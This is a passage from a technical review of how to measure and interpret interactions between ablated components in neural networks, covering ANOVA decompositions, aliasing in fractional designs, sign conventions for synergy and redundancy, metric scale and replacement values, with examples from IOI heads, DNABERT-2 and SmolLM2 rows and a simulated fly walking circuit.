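Variance can reveal interactions that cancel on average. Hooker's superset measure adds up the variance of every term whose set contains a given pair. When coalitions are equally likely, the measure equals the mean squared second difference divided by 16, because each coefficient F(T) with i and j in T enters the second difference with weight ±4. In MAJORITY, the pair's own share is 0, but its superset measure is 1/16, a quarter of the total variance. The measure is 0 only if the pair has no interaction in any context. An analyst can estimate it by sampling contexts and averaging the squared second differences,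 though measurement noise will push the estimate upward.

### How the distribution changes the result

Now keep each component intact with probability p, and let x_i be 1 if component i is intact and 0 otherwise. The ANOVA terms are

g_T = I_p(T) · Π_{i∈T} (x_i − p), with variance I_p(T)² · [p(1−p)]^|T|.

Here I_p(T) is the expected discrete derivative from the earlier scale of contexts. The table gives the percentage of variance at each order.

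| Probability of keeping each head | AND: singles, pair | OR: singles, pair | MAJORITY: singles, pairs, triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 67, 33 | 67, 33 | 75, 0, 25 |
| 0.9 | 95, 5 | 18, 82 | 32, 57, 11 |

In MAJORITY, the pairs' share of the variance rises from zero to more than half, although the model is the same. Most of the damage at p = 0.9 comes from coalitions with exactly two heads ablated. As p approaches 1, the pairs' share approaches 100%. A claim that a model is "mostly additive" therefore applies only to the ablation distribution the analyst used.

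If the components' states are dependent, the terms can be correlated and their variances may not add up to the total. The states are dependent in an experiment that always ablates exactly ten heads, because one head's state then carries information about the others. They are also dependent under the Shapley weights, which are larger for coalitions with nearly all or nearly no heads intact.

*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) uses this framework to classify methods that explain predictions by input features. These methods can replace a missing feature with a fixed baseline, with values drawn independently of the remaining features, or with values that fit the remaining features. For components, the first corresponds to zero or mean ablation, the second to resample ablation averaged over many prompts,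 and the third to the prediction from intact heads mentioned earlier. The paper proves that the first two give the same result if the model is linear and the baseline is the mean. If mean and resample ablation use the same reference prompts and still give different average scores, something downstream of the ablated heads must be nonlinear.

Interaction indices also differ in how much of the larger interactions they include in a score. A "pure" interaction effect includes none of them and equals the dividend. A "full" effect includes all of them and equals the discrete derivative with everything else intact. "Partial" effects, such as Shapley interactions, include a share. In a sentiment model, the word "but" in "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" had a negative pure effect and positive partial and full effects, because including its interactions with the other words reversed the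 sign.

Fumagalli and colleagues also prove that for a single prediction, the ANOVA term of a set equals its dividend. In their result, the feature values are random and the game is defined by which features the analyst fixes. In a factorial experiment, the on/off states themselves are random, so the two quantities can differ, as in the MAJORITY example, where the pairs have dividends of 1 and ANOVA terms of 0. If the reference distribution has every component ablated with certainty (p = 0), the ANOVA term for T in the intact model equals its dividend, m(T).

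The paper also defines a game in which the value of a set of features is the variance they explain. For independent features, the dividends of this game are variances, so they cannot be negative. In a model of California house prices, latitude and longitude had a negative pair term, which the paper interprets as redundancy. The negative sign must come from the correlation between the two features in the data. An analyst who ablates heads independently would never get a negative term from this game, even for heads that fully replace each other.

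### Fractional designs and aliasing

A full design with 15 components needs 32,768 runs. *Fractional factorial designs*, a chapter of an online statistics course, explains that this may be wasteful because, with five factors, half of the 32 runs serve to estimate interactions among three or more factors, which are often small. A fractional design tests only a chosen subset of the combinations, but this causes aliasing, where two different effects produce the same pattern in the runs and the data cannot separate them.

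In an example with three heads, heads 1 and 2 form an AND and head 3 does nothing. A half fraction uses the four coalitions, out of eight, in which head 3 is intact exactly when heads 1 and 2 are in the same state.

| Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | intact | 1 |
| intact | ablated | ablated | 0 |
| ablated | intact | ablated | 0 |
| ablated | ablated | intact | 0 |

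For every head, the average score is 1/2 when the head is intact and 0 when it is ablated, so all three heads have an estimated main effect of 1/2. Head 3 is irrelevant but looks as important as the other two, because its estimate is the sum of its own effect, 0, and the interaction effect of heads 1 and 2, 1/2. The other four coalitions give head 3 an effect of −1/2, which makes it look harmful, and only the full design of all eight coalitions shows that its effect is 0.

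The NIST handbook page *Confounding (also called aliasing)* describes the same pattern for any three factors: each main effect is aliased with the interaction of the other two. The design works only if those interactions are small, which the handbook calls the sparsity-of-effects assumption. This assumption is risky for a network in which some heads take over from others.

Larger designs can separate main effects from pair interactions. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tests four parts of a coding agent in eight combinations instead of 16, with the fourth part's level set by the product of the other three levels. This is a resolution IV design, so pair interactions are aliased with each other but not with main effects. The interaction of parts 1 and 2, for example, cannot be separated from that of parts 3 and 4. As *Effect Aliasing in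 Observational Studies* (2024) points out, the main effects can still be identified even though the model with all pairs cannot.

Estimating every pair interaction without further assumptions requires at least one run for each unknown: the average, the n main effects and the n(n−1)/2 pairs. That is 352 runs for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit and 10,441 for all 144 heads. Sparse Fourier estimators can use fewer runs if most effects are close to zero.

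Many studies choose the ablated components at random, which makes aliasing less systematic but does not eliminate it. With a finite number of random masks (choices of which components to ablate), the columns for two pairs of components can be identical or nearly identical (Erramilli, 2026, *Mechanistic Tomography*). A synthetic test in that paper gave an irrelevant component the same pattern as a relevant one in every mask used for fitting. Fitting on those masks could not distinguish the two components, but a separate set of masks could expose the error.

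Masks that leave most heads intact are the most relevant to the intact model, but they give little information about the interaction between any two heads. If each head is independently kept with probability 0.9, two given heads are ablated together in only 1% of masks.

### Comparing models on held-out ablations

Erramilli tests for interactions by fitting an additive model to some ablations, checking its predictions on others, and adding pair terms only if they reduce the error. He applied this test to three groups of heads in the IOI circuit: the three Name Movers, the eight Backup Name Movers and the two Negative Name Movers.

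Under mean ablation, ablating the Name Movers lowered the logit difference by 0.304, and ablating the Negative Name Movers raised it by 2.270. These effects sum to a rise of 1.966, but ablating both groups together raised the logit difference by only 0.136. The gap of 1.830 was the largest of the three pairwise interactions. Erramilli attributes it to the Negative Name Movers having little to suppress once the Name Movers no longer write the answer. A three-way interaction of 0.319 remained (0.601 under zero ablation), so pairwise interactions do not fully describe how the three groups combine.

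In a separate experiment with 240 masks, an additive model based on the number of heads ablated in each group explained 75% of the variance on held-out masks. Adding the interaction between Name Movers and Negative Name Movers raised this to 89%, and including all three pairwise interactions raised it to 91%. Pair terms are not always needed. For refusals in the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, a calibrated additive model explained 98% of the variance, and Erramilli detected no improvement from adding pairs.

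### Two rows of a DNA model

In *Structure is not mechanism*, Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) used the same approach on DNABERT-2, a transformer trained to fill in masked parts of DNA sequences. Their components were rows of the last weight matrix in a feed-forward layer. Each row computes one entry of the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream, so setting the row to zero removes that entry. They studied ten rows with unusually large activations.

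They measured the model's loss, the average negative log probability of the correct token, on 4,453 masked tokens from 256 stretches of the human genome. The masked tokens were the same in every run. Two rows in layer 9, numbered 264 and 294, gave these results:

| Rows ablated | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| 264 | 0.0218 |
| 294 | 0.0064 |
| both | 2.0400 |

The damage dividend is 2.0400 − 0.0218 − 0.0064 = 2.0118. The joint damage is about 72 times the sum of the separate damages. Together, the separate damages correspond to a reduction of about 3% in the typical probability of the correct token, while the joint ablation divides that probability by almost 8. An analyst who ablated one row at a time would have dismissed both rows. Halving the weights in both rows instead gave a much smaller but still positive interaction of 0.0528.

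In a factorial analysis of the same four losses, each row has a main effect of about 1.0 and the pair has an interaction effect of about 1.0, so each of the three effects accounts for roughly a third of the variance, as in OR. Both main effects are large because half of the runs used to compute each one have the other row ablated.

To find out whether interactions mattered more widely among the ten rows, Tzanakakis and colleagues ablated them in 118 combinations of two or more. They used 78 combinations to fit their models, 20 to tune them and 20 to test them. The simplest model added up the damage measured when each row was ablated alone. A second rescaled that sum, a third fitted a new additive coefficient for each row, and a fourth also added a term for each of the 45 pairs. The table shows R² on the test combinations, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting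 the average.

| Model | Weights halved | Weights set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted additive model | 0.517 | 0.581 |
| Additive model with 45 pair terms | 0.888 | 0.790 |

With halved weights, the sum of separate damages had an R² of −0.023, slightly worse than predicting the average. Adding pair terms to the fitted additive model reduced the mean absolute error by 54.7% for halved weights (95% interval 15.0% to 56.1%) and by 24.4% for full ablation (17.2% to 28.8%). The researchers also divided the 118 combinations into new fitting, tuning and test sets 100 times, and the pair model had the lower error every time for both halved weights and full ablation.

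Rows 264 and 294 had the largest of the 45 pair coefficients at both strengths. This is good evidence that the interaction is real, because none of the combinations used for fitting ablated only those two rows. The sizes of the coefficients are less certain, because the model fit 55 coefficients to only 78 combinations and the best amount of shrinkage varied widely between splits of the data. At full ablation, the pair model left about a fifth of the variance unexplained, which could be due to interactions among three or more rows or to the small sample.

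Tzanakakis and colleagues present the result as an existence proof from one model. Their measurements on another, the text model SmolLM2-1.7B, support that caution, since the sign of the interaction in layer 7 differed from pair to pair. The table gives increases in loss as percentages of the intact model's loss.

| Rows ablated | Sum of separate increases | Joint increase | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
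| 227 and 161 | 986.1 | 866.6 | −119.5 |
| 227 and 749 | 701.1 | 772.9 | +71.8 |
| 161 and 749 | 289.4 | 2.1 | −287.3 |

The last pair, rows 161 and 749, gave the strangest result. Ablating row 161 alone raised the loss by 287.2%, and ablating row 749 alone raised it by 2.2%, but ablating both did almost no damage. A failure to restore the weights between runs could produce the same pattern, so the researchers repeated the measurements with separate code and got identical values. They offer no mechanism for the effect. They ablated the three rows singly and in pairs but not all together, so it is unknown whether ablating row 749 would still prevent the damage from row 161 when row 227 is also ablated.

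## What the sign of an interaction means

The pairs of rows in SmolLM2 had interactions of both signs. By the usual rule, a positive second difference of v means synergy and a negative one means redundancy. This rule gives the right answer for AND (+1) and OR (−1), but it assumes that v is a score rather than a measure of damage, that only two components are involved, and that both help the task.

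### Score and damage

When computed on damage, the pair's score d({1,2}) − d({1}) − d({2}) is −1 for AND and +1 for OR, the opposite of the signs for v.

Some recent papers measure damage but use "synergy" and "redundancy" as if they were measuring v. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) ablated pairs of attention heads in a network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. Ablating two first-layer heads together damaged the logit difference by 0.732, while the damages from ablating each alone added up to 2.244. The paper calls the difference of −1.512 redundancy, but by the rule for v the interaction is a synergy of +1.512. The paper's label makes some sense, because the two damages overlap and the second ablation adds less damage after the first. But it could mislead readers into thinking that the network can do without one of the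 heads.

These two heads are not a plain AND either, because when one of them is missing, the other lowers the score. At least one head must cause damage of 1.122 or more (half of 2.244) when ablated alone, and ablating its partner as well recovers at least 0.39.

*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) uses the same convention for attention heads and selected MLP components in medical language models. In AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect was less than the sum of the separate effects by 1.806, or 23.7%. The paper describes this as redundancy, but if the effects measure damage, it is again synergy. The paper also cautions that this is a single, unreplicated measurement.

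*Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), divides the joint damage from switching off several heads by the sum of their individual damages. For the ten most influential heads, the ratio was 0.963 for one form of sycophancy and between 1.27 and 1.48 for two others. The paper takes the higher ratios as a sign of dependencies between heads. For a pair, however, a ratio above 1 indicates redundancy, and for ten heads the ratio combines interactions of every order.

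*ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) also measures damage, using simulations of a fly's nervous system. It calls two neurons "synergistic" if the network can lose either one but not both. By the rule for v, such neurons are redundant.

The table converts these conventions by applying each to AND and OR.

| Source | Score for a pair | AND | OR | How the source reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
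| *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* | second difference, computed from losses | +1 | −1 | positive: synergy; negative: redundancy |
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues, INT | second difference of one head and the rest of the model | +1 | −1 | positive: the rest of the model amplifies the head |
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues, xINT | joint damage minus sum | −1 | +1 | negative: each head matters less without the other |
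| Gong and colleagues | joint change in logits minus sum | −1 | +1 | joint effect beyond the separate effects |
| Mahdavi and colleagues | joint damage minus sum | −1 | +1 | positive: jointly required; negative: saturating damage |
| *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* | joint effect minus sum | −1 | +1 | positive: coupling; negative: redundancy |
| *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* | joint damage minus sum | −1 | +1 | negative: redundancy |
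| *Gotta Catch them all* | joint damage divided by sum | 1/2 | undefined (1/0) | above 1: dependencies between heads |

Multiplying a "joint minus sum" score by −1 gives the second difference of v with all other components intact. If r is the ratio of the joint damage to the sum of the separate damages, the second difference is (1 − r) times that sum. It is negative for the two DNABERT-2 rows, where the joint damage far exceeded the sum, so the components in those rows are classed as redundant.

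In one paper, Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat both a positive INT and a negative xINT as signs of synergy. For example, Induction head 5.5 has a positive INT with the rest of the model and a negative xINT with S-Inhibition head 8.6. They found a negative xINT, and therefore synergy, for all 36 pairs of an S-Inhibition head with a Duplicate Token, Induction or Previous Token head.

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports "synergy" and "redundancy" for pairs of attention heads, but no conversion exists between its scores and the sign of an interaction. Its synergy is information that only the two heads together provide, both at one step and at the next, and its redundancy is information that they share at both steps. These scores describe the heads' activity, not how the output changes when the heads are removed.

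### A walking circuit in a simulated fly

Mahdavi and colleagues used a published 4,604-neuron simulation of fly walking, based on a connectome (a map of an animal's neurons and their connections). The simulation's creators had reduced the walking circuit to 148 neurons: one that receives the stimulus, 144 motor neurons and three interneurons, numbered 277, 617 and 1167. Damage is the loss in a score for rhythmic motor activity, averaged over 32 random settings of the simulation's parameters. The 148-neuron circuit had a damage of 0.017. Removing any one, any two or all three of the interneurons raised the damage to 0.912.

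For neurons 277 and 617, the researchers report a pair score of −0.89. Removing either neuron stops the walking rhythm, so removing the other as well has almost no further effect. The second difference of v is +0.89, a synergy close to a full AND.

The 24 random pairs tested elsewhere in the network all scored 0.000. Removing these pairs did no damage, so the zeros do not mean that the neurons make separate, additive contributions to walking. The measure counts only losses, so a pair whose removal improved the rhythm would also score 0.

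The remaining pairs scored between −0.06 and −0.10, and the third-order term was +0.058. These values do not match those calculated from the damages in the 148-neuron circuit, where every pair of interneurons scores 0.017 + 0.912 − 0.912 − 0.912 = −0.895 and the triple scores +0.895. The researchers may have measured the interactions in the full network, where other neurons can substitute for 1167. Neuron 86 can partly do so, since using it in place of 1167 in the small circuit lowers the damage from 0.912 to 0.078.

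### Three components

A value of +0.058 or +0.895 doesn't show whether three neurons are synergistic or redundant, because a triple's dividend can be positive in either case. The dividend is 1 − 0 + 0 − 0 = +1 if a model needs all three of its heads, and 1 − 3 + 3 − 0 = +1 if any one of them is enough.

The two cases have the same sign because a triple's dividend is the change in a pair's second difference when the third head is switched on.

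| Game | Pair, third head ablated | Pair, third head intact | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-head AND | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Three-head OR | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| MAJORITY | +1 | −1 | −2 |

In the AND, the third head creates a synergy between the other two. In the OR, it removes a redundancy. Both changes are +1.

Measuring damage does not help, because it only swaps AND and OR, and the triple still gets +1 in both. An AND of k heads has a dividend of +1 for the full set, while an OR of k heads has +1 if k is odd and −1 if k is even. The sign can therefore distinguish them only when k is even.

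The pair scores distinguish an AND from an OR. When the interaction is computed on damage, each pair in a three-head AND scores −1 and each pair in a three-head OR scores 0. In the 148-neuron walking circuit, the pair scores of −0.895 show that the three interneurons form an AND.

### Signs that depend on context

In MAJORITY, the sign for a single pair can also reverse when another head is ablated. So what Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising (restoring components in a corrupted run) and noising (corrupting components in a clean run) would give a pair in MAJORITY opposite signs.

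A plain average over contexts hides the reversal. Mahdavi and colleagues avoid this by averaging the positive and negative parts of a pair's score separately. If the two contexts have equal weight, a pair in MAJORITY gets 1/2 for each part, whereas the plain average is 0. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* takes the largest positive and the largest negative second difference over all contexts, which gives such a pair a synergy of 1 and a redundancy of 1. But a maximum can come from one unusual context, so it doesn't show how often the heads interact that way.

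### Components that lower the score

Suppose either of two heads alone lowers the score by 1, and adding the other lowers it no further. The values are 0 with neither head and −1 with one or both, so the second difference is −1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = +1. The sign is positive even though the heads duplicate each other. If the score falls by 1 only when both heads are intact, the second difference is −1.

*How does This Interaction Affect Me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) reports the same pattern in a sentiment classifier's response to "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie". Each adjective makes the prediction more negative, but by less when another is already present. The second difference for "bad" and "awful" is therefore positive, and so is their Shapley–Taylor index. Tsang and colleagues object that readers would expect a negative score for two negative words.

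Their own method, Archipelago, gives a group of words the score v(T) − v(∅), its total effect when all other words are absent. This is negative for "bad" and "awful", and −1 for the two harmful heads above. The score matches a reader's intuition about sentiment, but it would be negative even if the words did not interact. Archipelago therefore detects interactions separately. It computes the second difference with all other words present and again with all of them absent, squares both values, and averages the squares. Squaring prevents opposite signs from cancelling, so a pair in MAJORITY gets a strength of 1. But it also discards the sign, and neither the score nor the strength indicates whether the words repeat or reinforce each other.

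Reversing the score is simpler. If v measures how negative the review is, both words raise v and their second difference is negative, which correctly indicates redundancy under the usual rule.

Reversing the score does not help when one component raises it and the other lowers it. Suppose head A adds 1 to the score and head B halves whatever A adds. The score is 0 with neither head, 1 with A alone, 0 with B alone and 1/2 with both, so the second difference is −1/2. The heads are not redundant, because B cannot replace A. Reversing the score would make the second difference +1/2, and the suppression would look like synergy.

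The IOI circuit contains such pairs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that all eight pairs of an S-Inhibition head and a Negative Name Mover have a positive xINT, and so a negative second difference. Without S-Inhibition head 8.6, the harm done by head 10.7 falls from 1.25 to 0.62, and that done by head 11.10 falls from 0.83 to 0.41. Head 8.6 gives these two heads more to suppress rather than duplicating them.

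Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that a head may seem redundant because another head suppresses it. But their example is wrong, because they name head 9.9 as the suppressor and Wang and colleagues classify that head as a Name Mover.

Whether a head helps or harms can depend on context. Ablating backup head 11.2 raises the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model but lowers it by 0.24 once the Name Movers are off. Head 10.7 likewise changes from harmful to helpful. An interaction score is therefore easier to interpret alongside the effect of each component with and without the other.

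### Different mechanisms with the same sign

Even for two helpful components in a fixed context, the sign does not determine the mechanism. A positive second difference can come from a chain, in which head 1 writes a signal and head 2 copies it to the output, or from two separate inputs to a later component that needs both. A negative second difference can come from a backup, in which head 2 writes the answer only if head 1 has not, or from a saturated output, in which both heads always write the answer and one copy is enough for the full score.

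Ablating head 1 while holding head 2 at its output from the intact model distinguishes the mechanisms in both cases.

| Mechanism | Second difference | Score with head 1 ablated | Score with head 1 ablated and head 2 held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two necessary inputs | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Saturated output | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Gong and colleagues ablated the three Name Movers in the IOI circuit, which lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. When they also held the eight backup heads at their intact outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57 (± 0.09). If saturation were the only cause, there would be no further drop, so the backups' response compensates for part of the ablation. The comparison with other heads is less clear, because holding eight random heads fixed lowered the logit difference by 0.27, with a spread of ± 0.37.

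A change in scale could also look like backup behavior. GPT-2 normalizes the residual stream before each component reads it, dividing by a number that depends on the stream's size. Ablating a head can change that number and so rescale what other heads contribute. Gong and colleagues repeated the ablations with the divisors fixed at their intact values. About 80% of the growth in the backup heads' ablation effects remained, so rescaling explains only a small part of that growth.

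When the second difference is positive, the positions of the heads may already rule out a chain. Attention heads in the same layer cannot read each other's output, so the two first-layer heads in the jet classifier cannot form a chain. Heads 5.5 and 8.6 are in different layers, so they can. If they do, holding 8.6 fixed while ablating 5.5 should reduce the damage, but probably not to zero, because 5.5 also supplies the other S-Inhibition heads.

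Other kinds of ablation give partial evidence. *Successor Heads* (2023) measures a head's direct effect by replacing its contribution only at the end of the model, where the change can't affect any later component. In the simple chain above, head 2 has a direct effect and head 1 has none. When two heads both feed into a later component, neither has a direct effect, but neither do the first two heads in a longer chain. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes an ablation that removes a head's influence on what later heads write but preserves its influence on where they attend. If fully ablating a head does damage but this ablation does not, the head was probably influencing where later heads attend.

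Mahdavi and colleagues say that the score of −0.89 for neurons 277 and 617 is consistent with a serial pathway but does not establish one. To test for one, they could remove 277 while making 617 follow its normal activity, then reverse the roles. If the walking rhythm returned in either case, the removed neuron must normally act through the other.

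## What the size of an interaction means

An interaction has the same unit as the score it is computed from. An interaction of 0.5 in logit difference is a different quantity from one of 0.5 in probability, and no constant factor converts one into the other.

Suppose a model chooses between two names, and each of two heads adds 2 to the logit difference L whether or not the other is intact. Their interaction in logits is 0. But the probability of the right name is 1/(1 + e^−L), an S-shaped function of L, so the same two heads can interact in probability. That interaction depends on the value of L when both heads are ablated.

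| Starting logit difference | Probability with neither, one, both | Interaction in logits | In probability | In log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02, 0.12, 0.50 | 0 | +0.28 | −0.46 |
| −2 | 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 | 0 | 0 | −0.87 |
| 0 | 0.50, 0.88, 0.98 | 0 | −0.28 | −0.46 |

The second head adds more near the bottom of the curve, where the first head has moved the model to a steeper part, and less near the top, where the curve flattens. The log probability (the loss with its sign reversed) keeps getting flatter as L rises, so heads whose effects on the logit add together always look redundant on that scale.

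The interaction is more extreme when the metric is accuracy. If L starts at −3, the model is right only when both heads are intact, so the heads act as an AND. If L starts at −1, either head alone is enough, so they act as an OR.

The last three columns correspond to three definitions of "no interaction" that *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) distinguishes: additivity in log-odds, probability and log-risk. A pair can satisfy one definition and violate the other two.

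### Removable interactions

*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) described this problem in memory research. Psychologists measured how often people recalled an item, but they wanted to know how much information remained in memory, and nobody knew the curve linking the two. If recall fell further in one group than in another, both groups could still have lost the same amount of information, or the group with the smaller drop could have lost more.

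An interaction is removable if some increasing transformation of the score makes it zero. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) explain in *On the interpretation of removable interactions* that only crossover interactions, in which one factor reverses the direction of the other's effect, are clearly not removable. They class an interaction as borderline if one factor has no effect in one condition. Of 66 significant interactions in a year of the journal *Psychology and Aging*, only four were crossovers.

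A transformation of the score keeps equal values equal, so the interaction in an AND stays positive and the interaction in an OR stays negative on every scale. However, measured scores are rarely exactly equal. If each head in an AND raised the score by even 0.01 on its own, some transformation could remove the interaction.

*Buy three but get only two* gives a quick test based on the three effects in a 2 × 2 design, which are the two main effects and the interaction. The smallest of them is always uninterpretable. For heads 5.5 and 8.6 of the IOI circuit, with all other heads intact, the main effects are 0.83 and 0.96, and the interaction is 0.25 (half the second difference of 0.50). The interaction is the smallest, so it is removable.

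No increasing transformation of the loss can remove the interaction between rows 161 and 749 in SmolLM2. Ablating row 749 raised the loss slightly when row 161 was intact but lowered it sharply when row 161 was ablated. An increasing transformation preserves the direction of each change, so it can't make the two effects equal.

An interaction can be convincing even if transforming the outcome scale could remove it. In DNABERT-2, ablating either of two rows raised the loss whether or not the other was intact, so a transformation of the loss could in principle remove their interaction. But it would have to make a rise in loss from 0.02 to 2.04 no larger than a rise from 0 to 0.0064. The interaction also remains when the outcome is measured as probability instead of loss, because only ablating both rows makes the correct token much less likely.

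Loftus explains that a curve that flattens towards the top can create the appearance of redundancy but not of synergy. Log probability follows such a curve as log-odds rise. So if two heads each raise the log-odds of the answer on a prompt and show synergy in log probability, they must also show synergy in log-odds. Redundancy in log probability, however, may be absent in log-odds.

### Choosing a score

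*The Context-Dependence of Mutations* (Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan, 2016) argues that researchers must first define independence. For mutations that affect how strongly two proteins bind, independent effects add in binding energy, so interactions should be measured in binding energy. The closest equivalent in a transformer is the logit difference, because components add their outputs to the residual stream and the logits are a nearly linear function of that sum. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this metric most when metrics disagree, though they recommend computing several.

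| Question | Score | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| How do components combine to favour one answer over another? | logit difference | can rise because the wrong answer lost support, even when an ablation damages the model indiscriminately |
| How well does the model predict text? | loss | barely changes once the right token is very likely |
| How often would the model produce this answer when sampling? | probability | weights a change in logits by the starting point |
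| Does the model still answer correctly? | accuracy | misses any change that does not cross the threshold |
| Did the output change at all? | KL divergence | includes changes irrelevant to the task |

The size of an effect can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured in logits, probability or log probability. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) calculates that raising a probability from 99% to 99.9999% requires adding 9.22 to the logit but changes the log probability by only 0.01.

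*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports an experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL in which patching MLP outputs at the subject's last token had a relative effect of 4.33 when measured by probability and 1.22 when measured by logit difference. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) also treats logit difference as a better measure of patching on the IOI task than the share of flipped predictions.

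KL divergence, which measures how far the ablated model's output distribution is from the intact one, can show an apparent interaction between heads whose effects add exactly in logits. For small changes, it grows with the square of the shift in logits. If two ablations shift the logit difference by x and y, the joint damage is proportional to (x + y)², which differs from the sum of the separate damages, x² + y², by 2xy. Heads that push in the same direction therefore look redundant, and heads that push in opposite directions look synergistic.

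Researchers can also estimate the scale from the data. *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps* estimated it for sets of mutations, removed the estimated curvature from the data, and measured the interactions again. Every dataset still had at least one significant interaction among four or more mutations.

Whichever scale the analyst chooses, the whole calculation has to use it. Many geneticists predict the fitness of a double mutant by multiplying the two single-mutant values, then subtract the prediction from the observed fitness. Chitra, Arnold and Raphael (2025) prove in *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis* that for pairs of mutations, this mixed formula gives the same sign as a calculation that uses ratios throughout, but a different size. For triples, the signs disagreed in about 28% of simulated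 cases and in 12% of 7,957 published yeast interactions.

### The replacement value

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson say that ablation can harm a model through deletion, which removes information the model needs, or through spoofing, which inserts misleading information, for example by making the model treat the prompt as a different one. To reduce spoofing, they replace a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. On the IOI task, for the median component, this did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation.

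Interactions depend on the replacement as well. Suppose two heads write the numbers x₁ and x₂, and a later component multiplies them. If the replacements are r₁ and r₂, the second difference is

x₁x₂ − r₁x₂ − x₁r₂ + r₁r₂ = (x₁ − r₁)(x₂ − r₂).

Let each head write 1 on half of the prompts and 3 on the other half. The table gives the average interaction over prompts.

| Replacement | Heads vary independently | Heads always write the same number |
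|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4 | 5 |
| Mean | 0 | 1 |
| Resampled, a different prompt for each head | 0 | 1 |
| Resampled, one prompt for both heads | 0 | 2 |

The mechanism is the same in every cell. Under mean ablation, the average interaction is the covariance of the two heads' outputs. When the heads vary independently, the interaction is +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half, so the average is zero. Under resample ablation, drawing both replacements from one prompt makes the average interaction twice as large as drawing them separately, so a study should report which method it used.

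The size of an interaction also depends on how fully the weights are ablated. If the two DNABERT-2 rows combined by multiplication, halving their weights instead of zeroing them would leave a quarter of the interaction, about 0.50. Tzanakakis and colleagues measured 0.0528, so the joint damage grows much faster than a product would predict as the ablation nears completion.

The optimal constant for one head can also depend on which other heads are ablated. Finding new constants for the joint ablation can only reduce the joint damage, which biases the result towards synergy. Keeping each head's constant fixed in all settings avoids this bias, but the joint ablation is then no longer optimal.

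### Normalization layers

Transformers normalize the residual stream, which makes contributions to the logits less additive. Suppose head A writes 3 units in the direction of the right answer, the rest of the stream has length 4 at right angles to it, and head B writes 12 units at right angles to both. The stream has length 5 without B and 13 with it. Normalization divides by that length, so A contributes 3/5 when B is ablated and 3/13 when B is intact. The second difference is 3/13 − 3/5 ≈ −0.37, even though B neither reads from A nor writes in the direction of the answer.

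If the analyst fixes the divisor at its value in the intact model, as Gong and colleagues did for the backup heads, A contributes 3/13 in both cases and the interaction is zero.

### Averages and noise

Averaging over prompts can hide interactions of any size, as in the earlier case of heads that form an AND on half of the prompts and an OR on the rest. It can also hide an artefact of scale. In the first table of this section, the interaction in probability is +0.28 for prompts starting at −4 and −0.28 for prompts starting at 0, so an equal mixture of the two averages to zero. Reporting the spread across prompts reveals both problems.

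Noise becomes a bigger problem as the order increases. An interaction of order t in one context adds and subtracts 2^t average scores. If each average comes from its own sample of prompts and has standard error s, the variances add up to 2^t·s², so the interaction has a standard error of 2^{t/2}·s.

| Order | Settings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.4s |
| 2 | 4 | 2s |
| 3 | 8 | 2.8s |
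| 4 | 16 | 4s |
| 8 | 256 | 16s |

Each setting needs 2^t times as many prompts to bring the error back down to s. There are 2^t settings, so the total number of runs grows as 4^t. A pair needs 16 times the original number for one setting, a triple needs 64 times, and a set of four needs 256 times.

Testing many sets raises the significance threshold further. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit form 325 pairs and 2,600 triples. With a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error rate by the number of tests, an interaction must exceed about 7.6s for a pair or about 12s for a triple to count as significant.

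Using the same prompts in every setting can reduce the standard error, because a prompt that is easy for the intact model is often easy for the ablated one, and this shared variation cancels. If the scores in any two settings have correlation ρ, the standard error becomes 2^{t/2}·s·√(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.9, it falls by more than two thirds. To estimate it, the analyst calculates the interaction for each prompt and uses the spread of those values. With resample ablation, the replacement prompts should also stay the same across settings.

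Averaging over contexts also reduces noise. Poelwijk and colleagues compare interactions measured from one reference state with interactions averaged over all backgrounds. For components, the averaged interactions are the Banzhaf interactions, up to a sign convention. In a full experiment on n components, where each measurement has an independent error with standard error s, the averaged interaction among t components has a standard error of 2^{t−n/2}·s. For a pair among eight heads, that is 0.25s, compared with 2s when the interaction is measured from one reference state. However, the averaged interaction describes many heavily ablated networks rather than the interaction near the intact model.

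### Ratios and control pairs

A raw interaction of 0.5 logits may be large for a weak pair and small for a strong one, so some studies divide by the separate effects:

|d({i,j}) − d({i}) − d({j})| / (|d({i})| + |d({j})|).

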